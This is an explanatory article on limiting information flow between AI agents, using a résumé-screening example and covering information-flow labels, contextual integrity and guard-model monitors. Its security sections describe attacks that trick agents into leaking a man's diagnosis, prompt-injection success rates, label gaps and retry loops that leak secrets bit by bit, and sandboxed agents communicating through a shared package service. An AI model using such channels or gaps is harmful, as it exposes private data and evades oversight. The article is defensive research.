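# Limiting what information passes between AI agents as a safety control

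## What need-to-know means for AI agents

Need-to-know is a security rule under which a person may receive information only if their work requires it. It comes from the handling of government and military secrets. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *need-to-know* as a decision by someone who holds official information that another person "requires access to specific official information to carry out official duties". In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described the military rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as an example of a broader principle, least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but the principle also leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused.

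Researchers now apply the need-to-know rule to AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks in steps, using tools and exchanging messages with other models. One agent may have a fact about a person that another should not use, such as the person's race, gender or diagnosis. The rule limits what the first agent may pass on. It is not yet clear whether the rule prevents misuse, because agents mostly write to each other in ordinary prose, which can reveal a fact without stating it.

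### How information moves between agents

A multi-agent system splits a task among several agents coordinated by a software framework. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, describe how one agent may plan the work while another retrieves information or calls a tool. Other agents may track progress. Developers split tasks this way for practical reasons. Lo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hiring with LLMs*, built a résumé screener from four agents so that an employer could change the scoring criteria without changing the part that reads résumés, and so that recruiters could trace how the system reached a score.

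According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents currently work together best when one treats another as a tool, sending it a prompt and getting back a response. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an open standard for connecting agents from different vendors, similarly has agents exchange text, files and structured data without access to each other's internal state. In such a design, the receiver has little information beyond what the sender chooses to send, so the message is an obvious place to put a control.

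Agents usually communicate in free text because language models already read and write it. Nobody has to agree on a format in advance, and the sender can report things the designer did not foresee. However, software cannot easily check what a free-text message contains. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Maris* that most multi-agent systems use unstructured natural language. Their own system instead uses messages made of fixed, typed fields because, they argue, converting prose into something a program can check is prone to error. An agent that delegates work also retells the task in its own words, as Ogundoyin and Ikram point out, so a protected fact often arrives as a paraphrase that a search for the original words would miss.

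Messages are only one route. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, list seven:

- the final output to the user
- messages between agents
- the inputs that agents send to tools
- the results that tools return
- shared memory, a store that several agents read and write
- logs
- files that the system produces

Of these routes, Ogundoyin and Ikram found that only messages and reads from shared memory identify a recipient, so a rule about who may know what is hard to apply directly to the others. Even a message may reach more agents than its sender needs it to. Cui and colleagues explain that in one mode of AG2, a widely used open-source framework, every agent's messages go to all the others.

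El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a case from an audit of healthcare systems in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. Anyone who checked only the final output would have missed this. Under a need-to-know rule, a scheduling agent would receive the patient's name and appointment preferences but no diagnosis. In the researchers' test scenarios, the median record held 29 sensitive fields, of which the task required three. Someone has to judge what a task requires before software can enforce the rule. For these scenarios, two experts in each field of work made that judgement, and they agreed substantially but not perfectly.

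Judging too strictly what an agent needs to know can also lead to bad decisions. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, in scenarios that included hiring, and distributed the facts so that the evidence all four shared favoured the wrong option. Groups running the strongest model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Nobody had told the agents to keep secrets, but they failed to volunteer what they knew or to press it once the group leaned the other way. A rule that withheld a decisive fact would leave a group in the same position.

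### A hiring example

Recruitment is a realistic setting for the problem. Mills (2026) reports in *When AI should—and shouldn’t—handle hiring* that hiring is becoming more automated, with AI helping to screen and organise candidates.

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a project engineer. An intake agent, the sender, reads her full application, including a form where she ticked "female", and writes a one-paragraph summary. A screening agent, the receiver, reads only the summary and scores it out of ten. The employer has decided that gender must not affect the score, so a need-to-know rule forbids the intake agent from passing on her gender. Gender is the sensitive attribute, written S in formulas, and the summary is the message, M.

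The résumé screener that Lo and colleagues built works in nearly this way. An extractor agent pulls six kinds of detail from a résumé and passes them to an evaluator agent. One of the six is "basic information", worth up to one of the ten available points. On many résumés this would include the applicant's name, which is often enough to guess gender.

### Disclosure, inference and use

The employer has to worry about three separate failures. Disclosure means the summary states the applicant's gender, either in the form's words or in a paraphrase such as "she" or "a mother of two". Inference means the screening agent can work out gender from proxies, which are other details that make it easier to guess. Use means gender, or a proxy standing in for it, changes the score.

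Disclosure can happen without inference, and inference can happen without use. A summary that opens "She has managed four projects" discloses gender, but the rest of it may contain no clues. Without the pronoun, a reader could then only guess from the share of women among applicants. A screening agent might be able to guess gender correctly nine times in ten and still award points only for professional certificates, so a man and a woman with the same certificates would get the same score.

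Information can also affect a decision without being disclosed. If the screening agent takes off a point for every career break, and more women than men have taken one, gender affects the scores through a proxy although no summary mentions it. This can happen without the agent inferring that the applicant is a woman.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) made this last idea precise. A program makes "proxy use" of a protected fact if the result of some intermediate step is strongly associated with the fact and causally influences the program's output. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) applies the same two conditions to membership of a protected class, which is closer to the hiring case.

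Datta and colleagues take their examples from the retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for predicting pregnancy from customers' shopping and marketing baby products accordingly. A retailer uses pregnancy directly if it takes the information from its pharmacy's prescription records, and by inference if it picks out customers whose purchases indicate pregnancy. If it chooses advertisements based on purchases unrelated to pregnancy, it does not use pregnancy, even though it could have inferred it. Datta and colleagues argue that a definition of use that forbade such harmless cases would be too restrictive to enforce in practice. They ask instead that a system "simulate ignorance" of the protected fact when it decides.

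Outcome statistics alone will not always show whether a system uses a trait such as pregnancy or gender. In another of their cases, the retailer also sends baby advertisements to people who are not pregnant and are unlikely to look at them. Receiving the advertisements is then unrelated to pregnancy overall, even though the retailer still uses a predictor of pregnancy to decide who gets them. A screening agent could hide its use of gender in the same way, by marking down enough men on other grounds to equalise the pass rates.

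Not all proxy use is wrong. Income may be a proxy for health, but a lender has good reason to look at it. A career break may be a proxy for gender, but it also means less recent experience. Datta and colleagues leave the decision about which uses are acceptable to human judgement, outside their mathematics.

### How weak cues add up

It is easy to underestimate how much can be inferred from proxies, because no single cue needs to be strong. By Bayes' rule, a reader updates the odds that the applicant is a woman by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio for each cue. The likelihood ratio is the share of women's applications that contain the cue, divided by the share of men's that do. This assumes that the cues are independent of one another within each gender.

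Suppose that equal numbers of women and men apply, and that the summary mentions three things (the percentages are invented):

| Cue in the summary | Women's applications | Men's applications | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A career break of a year or more | 12% | 4% | 3 |
| Volunteering at a primary school | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| A first degree in languages | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |

The calculation is then:

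odds after = 1 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9, or 9 to 1

probability of a woman = 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%

Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 women and 10,000 men, 18 women and 2 men would have all three cues in their applications. None of the cues states gender, so a filter for gendered words would let all three through.

Deleting the most revealing cue, the career break, still leaves odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, that the applicant is a woman. The result also depends on the starting odds. If four men apply for every woman, all three cues together give 2.25 to 1, about 69%. The weakest assumption is that the cues are independent. If people volunteer at schools only during career breaks, and everyone on a break does so, the volunteering adds nothing and the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, about 82%.

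*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that arranges a meeting for someone with a private reason for being unavailable. Removing words such as "medical" from the agent's messages may not hide the reason, since the pattern of free and busy times can still point to it. The paper therefore measures inference separately from direct exposure, by how much more accurately an attacker guesses the private fact with the internal traffic than with the public output alone.

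### Causal and correlational leaks

A revealing sentence can get into the summary in two ways, and they call for different remedies. Suppose the intake agent writes this about the applicant:

"A warm and supportive colleague who would help the team run smoothly."

Suppose also that, given the same application with "male" ticked, it writes about a confident engineer who would lead the team well. That is a causal leak: the message would have read differently had the sender received a different value of the attribute. Now take another sentence:

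"Returned to engineering in 2023 after a fourteen-month career break."

The intake agent would write the same thing for a man with the same work history. This is a correlational leak, because it reveals gender only through a proxy already in the application.

Testers can look for causal leaks by changing only the gender on the form and running the intake agent again. They need many runs of each version because a language model's wording varies from one run to the next. If the summaries do not differ systematically, the intake agent comes close to what computer scientists call noninterference, which means that changing a secret input does not change what the receiver sees. The summaries will still include the career break, which can hint at gender.

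Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, explain why passing such a test does not rule out inference. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's record in a database will barely change the published result. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. The guarantee limits the effect of Ada's own record, but Byron's record also contains information about her, because he inherited her genes. The published result can therefore reveal more about Ada than that limit suggests, because it can be strongly associated with her genes even when her own record barely affects it.

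Tschantz and colleagues separate a person's attribute from the data point that goes into the system. The hiring test changes the data point by ticking a different box on the application, but it doesn't change the applicant's past, and being a woman may have been part of why she took the break.

An employer can largely prevent the causal leak by removing gender from the application, including the first name and the pronouns in references, before the intake agent reads it. The correlational leak remains, and removing it means cutting or blurring true facts about the applicant's career, some of which the screening agent may need. The boundary between the two kinds of leak also depends on what the tester counts as "the gender" in an application. Few people would object to changing the tick-box and the name. Changing membership of a women's engineering society is more debatable, and going further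 means changing other facts about the applicant's history.

### Four positions

Researchers in four fields suggest different places to put the control. Computer security researchers propose information flow control, which labels gender as restricted and uses program code to block every flow the label forbids. Privacy researchers would judge each message by who receives it and why, since an agent that administers parental leave may need a fact that the screening agent must not have. Fairness researchers argue that the control belongs on the decision itself, because hiding gender does not stop its use when many other features also encode it. Information theorists accept that useful messages will usually reveal something, and try to measure and cap how much.

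They divide on four questions, which evidence can at least partly settle:

- Does an agent's wording give away what its instructions tell it to keep back? If it does, a rule that relies on the sender's discretion is weak even when the sender complies with its letter.
- Can the receiving agent infer the attribute, and does it act on what it infers? A leak that never changes a score is still a privacy problem, but it is not discrimination.
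- Do message restrictions hold in working systems, and how much do they damage the task? Labels and caps both look better on paper if nobody counts the useful information they block.
- Does withholding information lead to fairer decisions? The fairness researchers' objection is that it may not, even when the rule works exactly as its designers intended.

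## The case for enforcing the rule with data labels

Computer security researchers think a need-to-know rule should be enforced outside the language model. An employer could tell the intake agent not to mention gender, but a model can misunderstand its instructions, and other people can persuade it to ignore them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Ordinary code outside the model, called a reference monitor, would check every action the model requests against a written policy and refuse any that break it.

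A second model could do the checking instead. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) object that a checker that is right 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and that attackers can search for the inputs that make it fail. Even if an employer has no attackers to worry about, an intake agent that followed its instructions for 99% of 10,000 applicants would disclose the gender of 100 of them.

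Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested how easily people can get around written instructions. In one of their 105 scenarios, an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis and his ex-wife tries to get it. The agent's instructions tell it to act as a "strict state machine": whenever someone requests information, it must check who is asking, seek the man's consent and refuse without it. Against the kinds of attack that these instructions anticipated, agents leaked at most 3% of the sensitive items. Three new attacks did far better:

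- The ex-wife shares a document and invites the agent to fill in its section (52% of items leaked).
- She lists true and false claims about the man and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing, but the claims it leaves are the true ones (76%).
- She emails the agent to ask for a one-word reply, and asks for the details in a shared document (44%).

The agents tended not to see any of this as a request for information, so they never began the checks.

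Newer models are harder to fool. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested four of them on 105 standard prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in data the agent will read. The models resisted all of them on their own. The researchers then simulated a worst case by making sub-agents treat the planted text as their own task. Between 15% and 42% of the injections succeeded when no code checked the agents' actions, and none succeeded when code checked them. The case for outside enforcement therefore depends more on the harm it prevents when a model is fooled than on how often today's models are fooled.

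### From classified documents to noninterference

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published a mathematical model of the military rules for classified documents. Each document and each reader has a level, such as secret or unclassified. Readers may not open documents above their own level, and someone working with secret documents may not write to an unclassified one. The second rule applies whatever the person wants to write, so nobody has to judge whether the text reveals anything secret.

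In 1977, Kenneth Biba applied the same idea to trustworthiness. In his model, unreliable information should not influence actions that need reliable inputs. Security researchers call this integrity, as opposed to confidentiality. Most research on labels for AI agents concerns integrity, because its main purpose is to stop prompt injection. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence on whether labels would help an employer keep gender out of a score.

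Levels alone cannot express need-to-know, because permission to see medical records does not imply permission to see payroll. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Dorothy Denning, 1976) gave a more general treatment. Its labels form a lattice, an ordering in which some pairs of labels cannot be ranked against each other. Any two labels still have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Anything computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels. If each label is a list of permitted readers, the join contains only the readers on both lists. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, a document that draws on both files may go only to Bob and Cara.

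Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982 what such rules should achieve. Let s be the secret input, x all the other inputs, and f(s, x) everything the receiver sees. The system satisfies noninterference if

f(s, x) = f(s′, x) for all s, s′ and x.

In the hiring example, s is the gender field, x is the rest of the application and f(s, x) is the summary.

Since a language model's wording varies from run to run, what has to stay the same is the probability of each possible summary m:

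P(M = m | s, x) = P(M = m | s′, x) for all m, s, s′ and x.

Requiring only that the same summaries be possible for men and women would not be enough, because a summary could still be strong evidence of the person's sex. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* describes a system that shows Alice the word Bob has typed, except on rare occasions when a cosmic ray replaces it with a random word. Alice can never rule out any word Bob could have typed, but the word she sees is nearly always the right one. Similarly, an intake agent that used "she" for 99% of women and 1% of men would meet the requirement.

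When the receiver sees several messages, the probabilities have to match for the whole sequence, as in the definition in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019). Suppose the intake agent sends two messages and opens each with "Hello" or "Hi" with equal probability. For women it repeats the first greeting in the second message, and for men it switches. The receiver can't learn the applicant's gender from either message alone, but can by comparing the two greetings.

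Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, proved a form of probabilistic noninterference for every program in a small language they designed for building agents, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. Like most such guarantees, it doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. This usually matters little because one run reveals only about one bit, a small part of a secret such as a bank balance, but one bit is enough to reveal a two-valued gender field. An intake agent that crashed whenever the applicant was a woman would not violate the theorem, although the missing summary would reveal her gender to the screening agent.

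### Following a label through the hiring example

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that attaches labels to everything an agent reads and checks them before the agent uses a tool. Sending a message counts as using a tool. With the simplest version of their method, the intake agent's work would go as follows:

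1. The employer's software labels the data. The gender field may go to the intake agent and to an equality-monitoring service. The rest of the application may also go to the screening agent.
2. The intake agent reads the whole application. Its context, meaning all the text the model has in front of it, gets the join of the two labels, which leaves only the intake agent and the monitoring service as permitted readers.
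3. The agent writes its summary, and the summary inherits the context's label. Software cannot reliably tell which words in a prompt influenced which words in the reply, so FIDES assumes that all of them did.
4. The agent asks to send the summary. The code compares the recipient with the label, finds that the screening agent is not a permitted reader, and blocks the message.

The check uses the summary's data label and ignores its wording. It therefore blocks "a mother of two" as reliably as "female", and it also blocks the "warm and supportive colleague" sentence, which no search for gendered words would catch. The check still works if somebody has tricked the intake agent, because the agent plays no part in the decision.

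Data labels enforce the rule only if every route between the agents passes through the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents were running in separate sandboxes during internal evaluations and communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages. The sandboxes restricted direct connections, but the agents could all write to the service. A hiring system with a shared notes file would need to label that file too.

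The labelling code can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL, an earlier system that runs model-written code under similar checks. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it because of a secret condition. If the program leaves the variable unchanged because of that condition, CaMeL does not mark it, although the unchanged value reveals just as much. They also found that CaMeL runs inside a retry loop that its labels do not cover, so a program could get one bit of a secret from each blocked attempt and retry until it had the whole secret.

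### Label creep

The same check would have blocked a bare list of the applicant's engineering certificates, because once the intake agent has read the gender field, it can't send the screening agent anything. Restrictions accumulate as data moves through a system and nothing removes them, which security engineers call label creep. If one intake agent handles 200 applications in a single session, the first gender field it reads will block all 200 summaries.

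Label creep also occurs in conventional software, but engineers can analyse a program's code to see which inputs affect which outputs. No established method does this reliably for a language model.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that researchers use to test agents against prompt injection. Without label checks, a basic agent running GPT-4o completed most of the tasks. With label checks it completed far fewer in three of the four settings, even though nobody was attacking it:

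| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Travel was the exception because the policy let many of its tools run on untrusted data. The last column shows the full version of FIDES, which hides some data from the agent. The labels that caused these losses marked data as untrusted, not as secret, so the table does not show how many summaries an employer's rule about gender would block. Secrecy labels work by the same mechanism, though, and a rule covering only one field might block everything or almost nothing, depending on whether the agent ever reads that field.

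Splitting the work among more agents helps, because a label in one agent's context does not spread to another until they communicate. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this with random tasks of 20 tool calls and no language model. Each simulated agent kept the strictest label it had encountered. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced a restricted label or ran under one, since these are the calls a policy might block.

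Networks in which all messages passed through a central coordinator did worst. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, their share was about five percentage points higher than in a network where agents could communicate directly. The coordinator picks up a restricted label just by forwarding a message. Many agent systems are built this way, with one agent calling the others as tools.

Adding agents reduced the losses, but in densely connected networks the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few dedicated agents also helped in every network tested. An employer could follow this advice by starting a new intake agent for each applicant and leaving gender monitoring to another agent. Even the best network accumulated labels, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that some mechanism has to remove them.

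### Hiding the value from the agent

FIDES avoids some label creep by keeping restricted data out of the model's context. When a tool returns a value with a stricter label than the context has, the software stores the value and shows the model only a variable name. The intake agent would see something like "#form.gender" instead of "female". It could still pass that variable to the monitoring service, and the software would fill in the value before delivering it. Because the agent has not read the value, its context keeps the looser label and it is still allowed to send the summary.

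This is a strong protection in the hiring example, because a model cannot word a summary differently for women if nothing in its input depends on the gender field. The employer now has to trust whoever labelled the data rather than the model's discretion. If the applicant's first name or a referee's "she" has no label, the intake agent will read it. The employer must also trust the tools that receive the hidden value. A monitoring service that replied "thank you, Ms Jones" would reveal the applicant's gender unless its reply carried the same label.

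Hiding restricted text does not help when an agent has to read it to do its job. A reference letter full of pronouns may also contain the only evidence of how well the applicant led a team. FIDES can send such text to a separate, quarantined model that has no tools and returns its answer as another hidden variable. The main agent can pass the answer on without reading it, but the answer still carries the letter's label, so the screening agent is not allowed to receive it.

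Costa and colleagues therefore allow a policy to make exceptions for very small answers. For example, the quarantined model might answer yes or no to "Would the referee rehire this person?", and the policy could release the answer because it contains at most one bit. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, since an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. It protects gender much less well, because one bit is enough to convey "male" or "female". The applicant's gender could also influence a sincere answer. Garby and colleagues similarly complain that, on any given run, nobody can tell whether a released value is a harmless exception or a leak. The FIDES experiments did not use these exceptions.

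Zhou and colleagues instead use isolated sub-agents, which can read restricted data and still use any tools their labels permit. The sub-agent returns a sealed result, which the main agent can forward unopened but must take on the label of if it opens it. This is more flexible than a quarantined model, but the policies still reduced task completion in the simulated worst case, from 67–76% to 40–48%. These were 2026 models, so GPT-4o's difficulty handling variables can't be the only reason for such losses.

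### Secrets that affect which steps an agent takes

An agent can reveal a secret through what it does as well as through what it writes. Suppose the intake agent's plan includes the step "If the applicant is a woman, tell the screening agent about our scheme for people returning to work." The message contains no information from the form, but the screening agent can still infer the applicant's gender from its arrival.

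Security researchers call this an implicit flow. FIDES is designed to provide explicit secrecy, which covers the data that the agent's actions pass along but not what an observer learns from which actions it took, so some implicit flows may get through. Costa and colleagues argue that the stronger property, full noninterference, would be too restrictive because it would in effect forbid an agent to take any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

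*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) takes a stricter approach. The model must write a complete plan before it runs any tools. It writes the plan in a restricted language with only six kinds of step, so that a checker can trace every label through the plan in advance. If a step depends on a secret condition, the checker applies the secret's label to everything in both branches, so it would reject the plan to tell only women about the return-to-work scheme. A quarantined model's answer always keeps the labels of whatever the model read, because otherwise an agent could remove the labels from restricted data by asking for a summary.

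With the label checks on, SPA completed 29% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 53% without them. About half of all runs ended because the checker rejected the plan. The checks lowered the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero, a small gain because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all attacks. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the rejections to integrity rules, which forbid an agent from acting on outside data such as an emailed invoice. A system that enforced only a rule about gender might lose far fewer tasks.

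Strict tracking does not always reduce task completion this much. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent in their own programming language and left enforcement on throughout. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Attacks on the banking agent succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### Deciding what to release

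Sometimes the label is right but the message is harmless, as with the list of certificates. Declassification is the deliberate, authorised release of such information. It makes strict labels workable but brings judgement back into the system, so the protection is only as good as that judgement.

Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal around a release decision of this kind. The system keeps a register of sensitive records, their owners and their permitted recipients. Code outside the agent logs which records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For everyone else, it sends the protected records and the proposed text to a second model, which must reply with only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model does not receive the agent's conversation, so an attacker has no direct way to manipulate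 it.

FlowSeal cut the leak rate in the shared-document attack from 52% to 0.5%. For the attacks that used deletions and split requests, the rate fell to just over 2%. Agents using FlowSeal still completed 72% of harmless tasks, compared with 76% under the least restrictive prompt-based defence. Like FlowSeal, FIDES by Costa and colleagues places its check in the code around the model. Shim and colleagues instead describe FIDES as leaving enforcement to the model, which would make it vulnerable to the same attacks.

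FlowSeal comes with a proof that information derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the second model makes a mistake. When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that always answered "BLOCKED", leaks in the shared-document attack stayed low, at 1.3%, but the agents completed no harmless tasks. When the rule always answered "SAFE", the agents completed 79% of those tasks but leaked 25% of the sensitive items. Code guarantees that the check takes place, but keeping leaks low while still getting useful work done depends on a language model's judgement.

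The system also withheld too much. In another test, the data's owners would consent whenever an agent asked. FlowSeal's agents asked less often, which was the main reason they shared the information in only 33% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences.

A release check of this kind would probably catch "a mother of two" in a summary. It would have more trouble with "warm and supportive colleague", an ordinary description of an applicant. That phrase is a causal leak only if the intake agent would have described a man differently, which the second model can't tell from the one summary it sees. A content check therefore gives up some of the blanket ban's protection unless the system hides the gender field from the intake agent.

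Other designs limit how much a model's judgement can release. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model may point to evidence that a message is safe, but it cannot authorise the release by itself. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to one sender, one recipient and one exact text, so permission to send a particular summary does not extend to others. It does not control what the recipient does afterwards.

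A person could approve each release instead, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who get many such requests tire of them and stop checking. A recruiter with 200 summaries to read might easily do this.

### What noninterference allows

Suppose the employer gets all of this right. The software hides the gender field, the first name and every pronoun from the intake agent, and no other route exists. The summary then satisfies noninterference. Write X for the rest of the application. Once X is fixed, the probability of each summary M no longer depends on gender, S. In terms of mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another, this means

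I(M;S | X) = 0.

The employer cares about how much the summary by itself reveals about the applicant's gender, which is I(M;S), because the screening agent does not have the rest of the application. Someone who did have it would learn nothing more about the applicant's gender from the summary.

The two quantities are related. The information that M and X together give about S can be split in two ways:

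I(M,X;S) = I(X;S) + I(M;S | X)

I(M,X;S) = I(M;S) + I(X;S | M)

Since I(M;S | X) is zero, the right-hand sides give

I(M;S) = I(X;S) − I(X;S | M) ≤ I(X;S).

The summary can therefore reveal as much about gender as the rest of the application does, but no more. A program that simply copied out the whole application without the gender field would reach that limit and still satisfy noninterference. With the invented figures used earlier, a summary that kept all three cues would still make the reader 90% sure the applicant was a woman.

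In an extreme case, every woman who applies went to a women's college and mentions it, and no man does. X then determines S, so I(M;S | X) is zero even though a summary that names the college reveals gender with certainty. It would be zero even if the intake agent copied the gender field into the summary, because the rest of the application already reveals gender.

Noninterference is stricter than the formula here because it also covers combinations that never occur among real applicants, such as a women's college with "male" ticked. An agent that copied the field would fail on those combinations. To find causal leaks, a tester therefore has to invent such applications and run the agent on them.

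Labels on the gender field can thus stop causal leaks but not correlational ones. The employer could also label proxies, such as the dates of past jobs, but any agent that read those dates could then no longer send the screening agent a summary of the applicant's career. The software could hide the dates instead, but the screening agent would then have no way to judge recent experience.

There is also no natural cutoff for which fields to label, because clues vary in strength but a label either applies to a field or doesn't. A career break, for example, is a fairly strong clue and a languages degree a weak one. If only the strong clues are labelled, the weak ones can still add up, but labelling all of them brings back label creep, this time over most of the application.

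Security engineers could fairly answer that the labels have done what the employer asked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended. It suggests future research on replacing all-or-nothing labels with ones that record how much information an output contains about each input. An employer could then let a languages degree through and hold back a career break, but someone would first have to estimate how much each reveals about gender among applicants.

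## The case for judging each message by who receives it

Labels such as those in FIDES stay with a piece of data and restrict everything an agent writes after reading it. Privacy researchers instead judge each message separately. They think whether a fact may be shared depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and why it is sent, so a sentence that is acceptable in one message can be a violation in another.

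A list of permitted readers, like the one on the gender field earlier, covers part of this but handles conditions less well. Suppose the applicant writes in her covering letter, "Please tell the panel I took 2022 off to have my daughter." She has allowed one fact to reach one audience for one purpose. A reader list on her gender would block the message, and adding the panel to the list would also let them see every other message that reveals her gender. The employer might still want to block her message for reasons of fairness rather than privacy, because the fact could affect her score.

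### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) gave this view its standard form, arguing that people should gather and pass on information only in ways that suit its context and follow that context's norms. Nissenbaum (2007) points to the confidentiality rules of medicine and law as existing examples. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor expects the doctor to share it with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

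*Privacy Conductor* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that retrieve documents, describes each flow of information by five parameters. Two flows in the hiring example would look like this:

| Parameter | Acceptable flow | Unacceptable flow |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The applicant | The applicant |
| Sender | Intake agent | Intake agent |
| Recipient | Monitoring service | Screening agent |
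| Type of information | Gender | Gender |
| Transmission principle | Only for equality statistics | To help score the application |

The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes, such as "in confidence" or "with her consent", and it covers the purpose of the flow. A flow respects contextual integrity only if all five parameters fit the norms.

Sometimes a fact is sensitive only in relation to one person. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a test meeting in which Alice tells Karen about a surprise birthday party for Kate, who joins the call later. A model must then summarise the meeting for everyone, including Kate. No standard list of sensitive data includes birthday parties, so a filter built on such a list would let the secret through.

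This approach needs a source of norms. Researchers have surveyed people about short invented scenarios to learn which flows they consider appropriate, but existing norms can be bad. For example, employers once routinely asked women whether they planned to have children. The theory favors established norms by default, but critics can override them by showing that a different practice would serve the context better. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) notes a criticism that research on language models has adopted only part of the theory and neglects, for example, how norms change.

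### Data minimisation in law

Two major privacy laws contain something close to a need-to-know rule. One of them, the US health privacy law HIPAA, has a "minimum necessary" standard that requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the health information a purpose requires. They must also identify which staff need which kinds of information. The standard does not apply when one provider sends information to another for treatment, so a surgeon may properly receive a record that would be excessive for a billing clerk.

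The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader. Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and to keep it "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. Article 25 requires them to design their systems to meet these requirements. By default, a system should process only the data needed for each specific purpose, and this limit covers who can access the data as well as how much is collected. Sending every message to every agent by default is hard to reconcile with that.

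Both laws make necessity depend on purpose, as contextual integrity does. Neither tells an engineer how to check a paragraph of prose.

### Checking agents

The simplest option is to let the sending agent decide what to share. Ogundoyin and Ikram summarise earlier research in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but leaked it in about a third of interactions. *Privacy Conductor* cites findings like this as a reason to move the decision out of the model doing the task.

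One way to judge each message by who receives it is to give the decision to another agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes AirGapAgent, in which a "data minimiser" model filters a user's stored data before a second model talks to outsiders. Li and colleagues divide the work among three agents. An extractor lists what happened in a meeting, a checker sorts the items into private and public, and an executor writes the summary.

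In a 2026 version of the study, Li and colleagues compared these three agents with a single agent on meetings like Kate's. They also tested a single agent that followed the same three steps. The table gives the average share of summaries that leaked the secret or left out something everyone should have been told. In the two three-agent rows, the executor did not see the meeting transcript.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o: leaked | GPT-4o: omitted | Llama 3.1 70B: leaked | Llama 3.1 70B: omitted |
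|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23% | 12% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| One agent, same three steps | 2% | 32.5% | 3% | 27.5% |
| Three agents, private items marked | 8.5% | 10% | 13% | 23.5% |
| Three agents, public items only | 15% | 8.5% | 9% | 26% |

The single agent following the steps leaked least, so these results do not show that secrecy requires separate agents. With GPT-4o, the advantage of separate agents was that they left out much less of the useful information.

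The setup in the last row is the closest to a need-to-know rule, because the executor received only what the checker considered public. With GPT-4o, this setup still leaked private information 15% of the time, more than when the executor saw everything with the private items marked, although the margins of error overlap. An executor that sees only "public" items can leak only the private items that the checker mislabeled, but it has little chance of noticing those mistakes.

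### Monitors and guard models

Maris, the system by Cui and colleagues, checks messages between agents before delivering them. The developer writes a list of rules, each naming a source, a destination, the data that may not pass between them and the action to take if a message contains that data. One rule might block any message from the data analyst to the planner that contains a patient's name, gender, age or phone number. When an agent sends a message covered by a rule, Maris first passes it to a separate language model, which has no tools, to look for the forbidden data. If the model finds any, Maris follows the rule and either blocks the message, masks the data or lets the message through with a warning.

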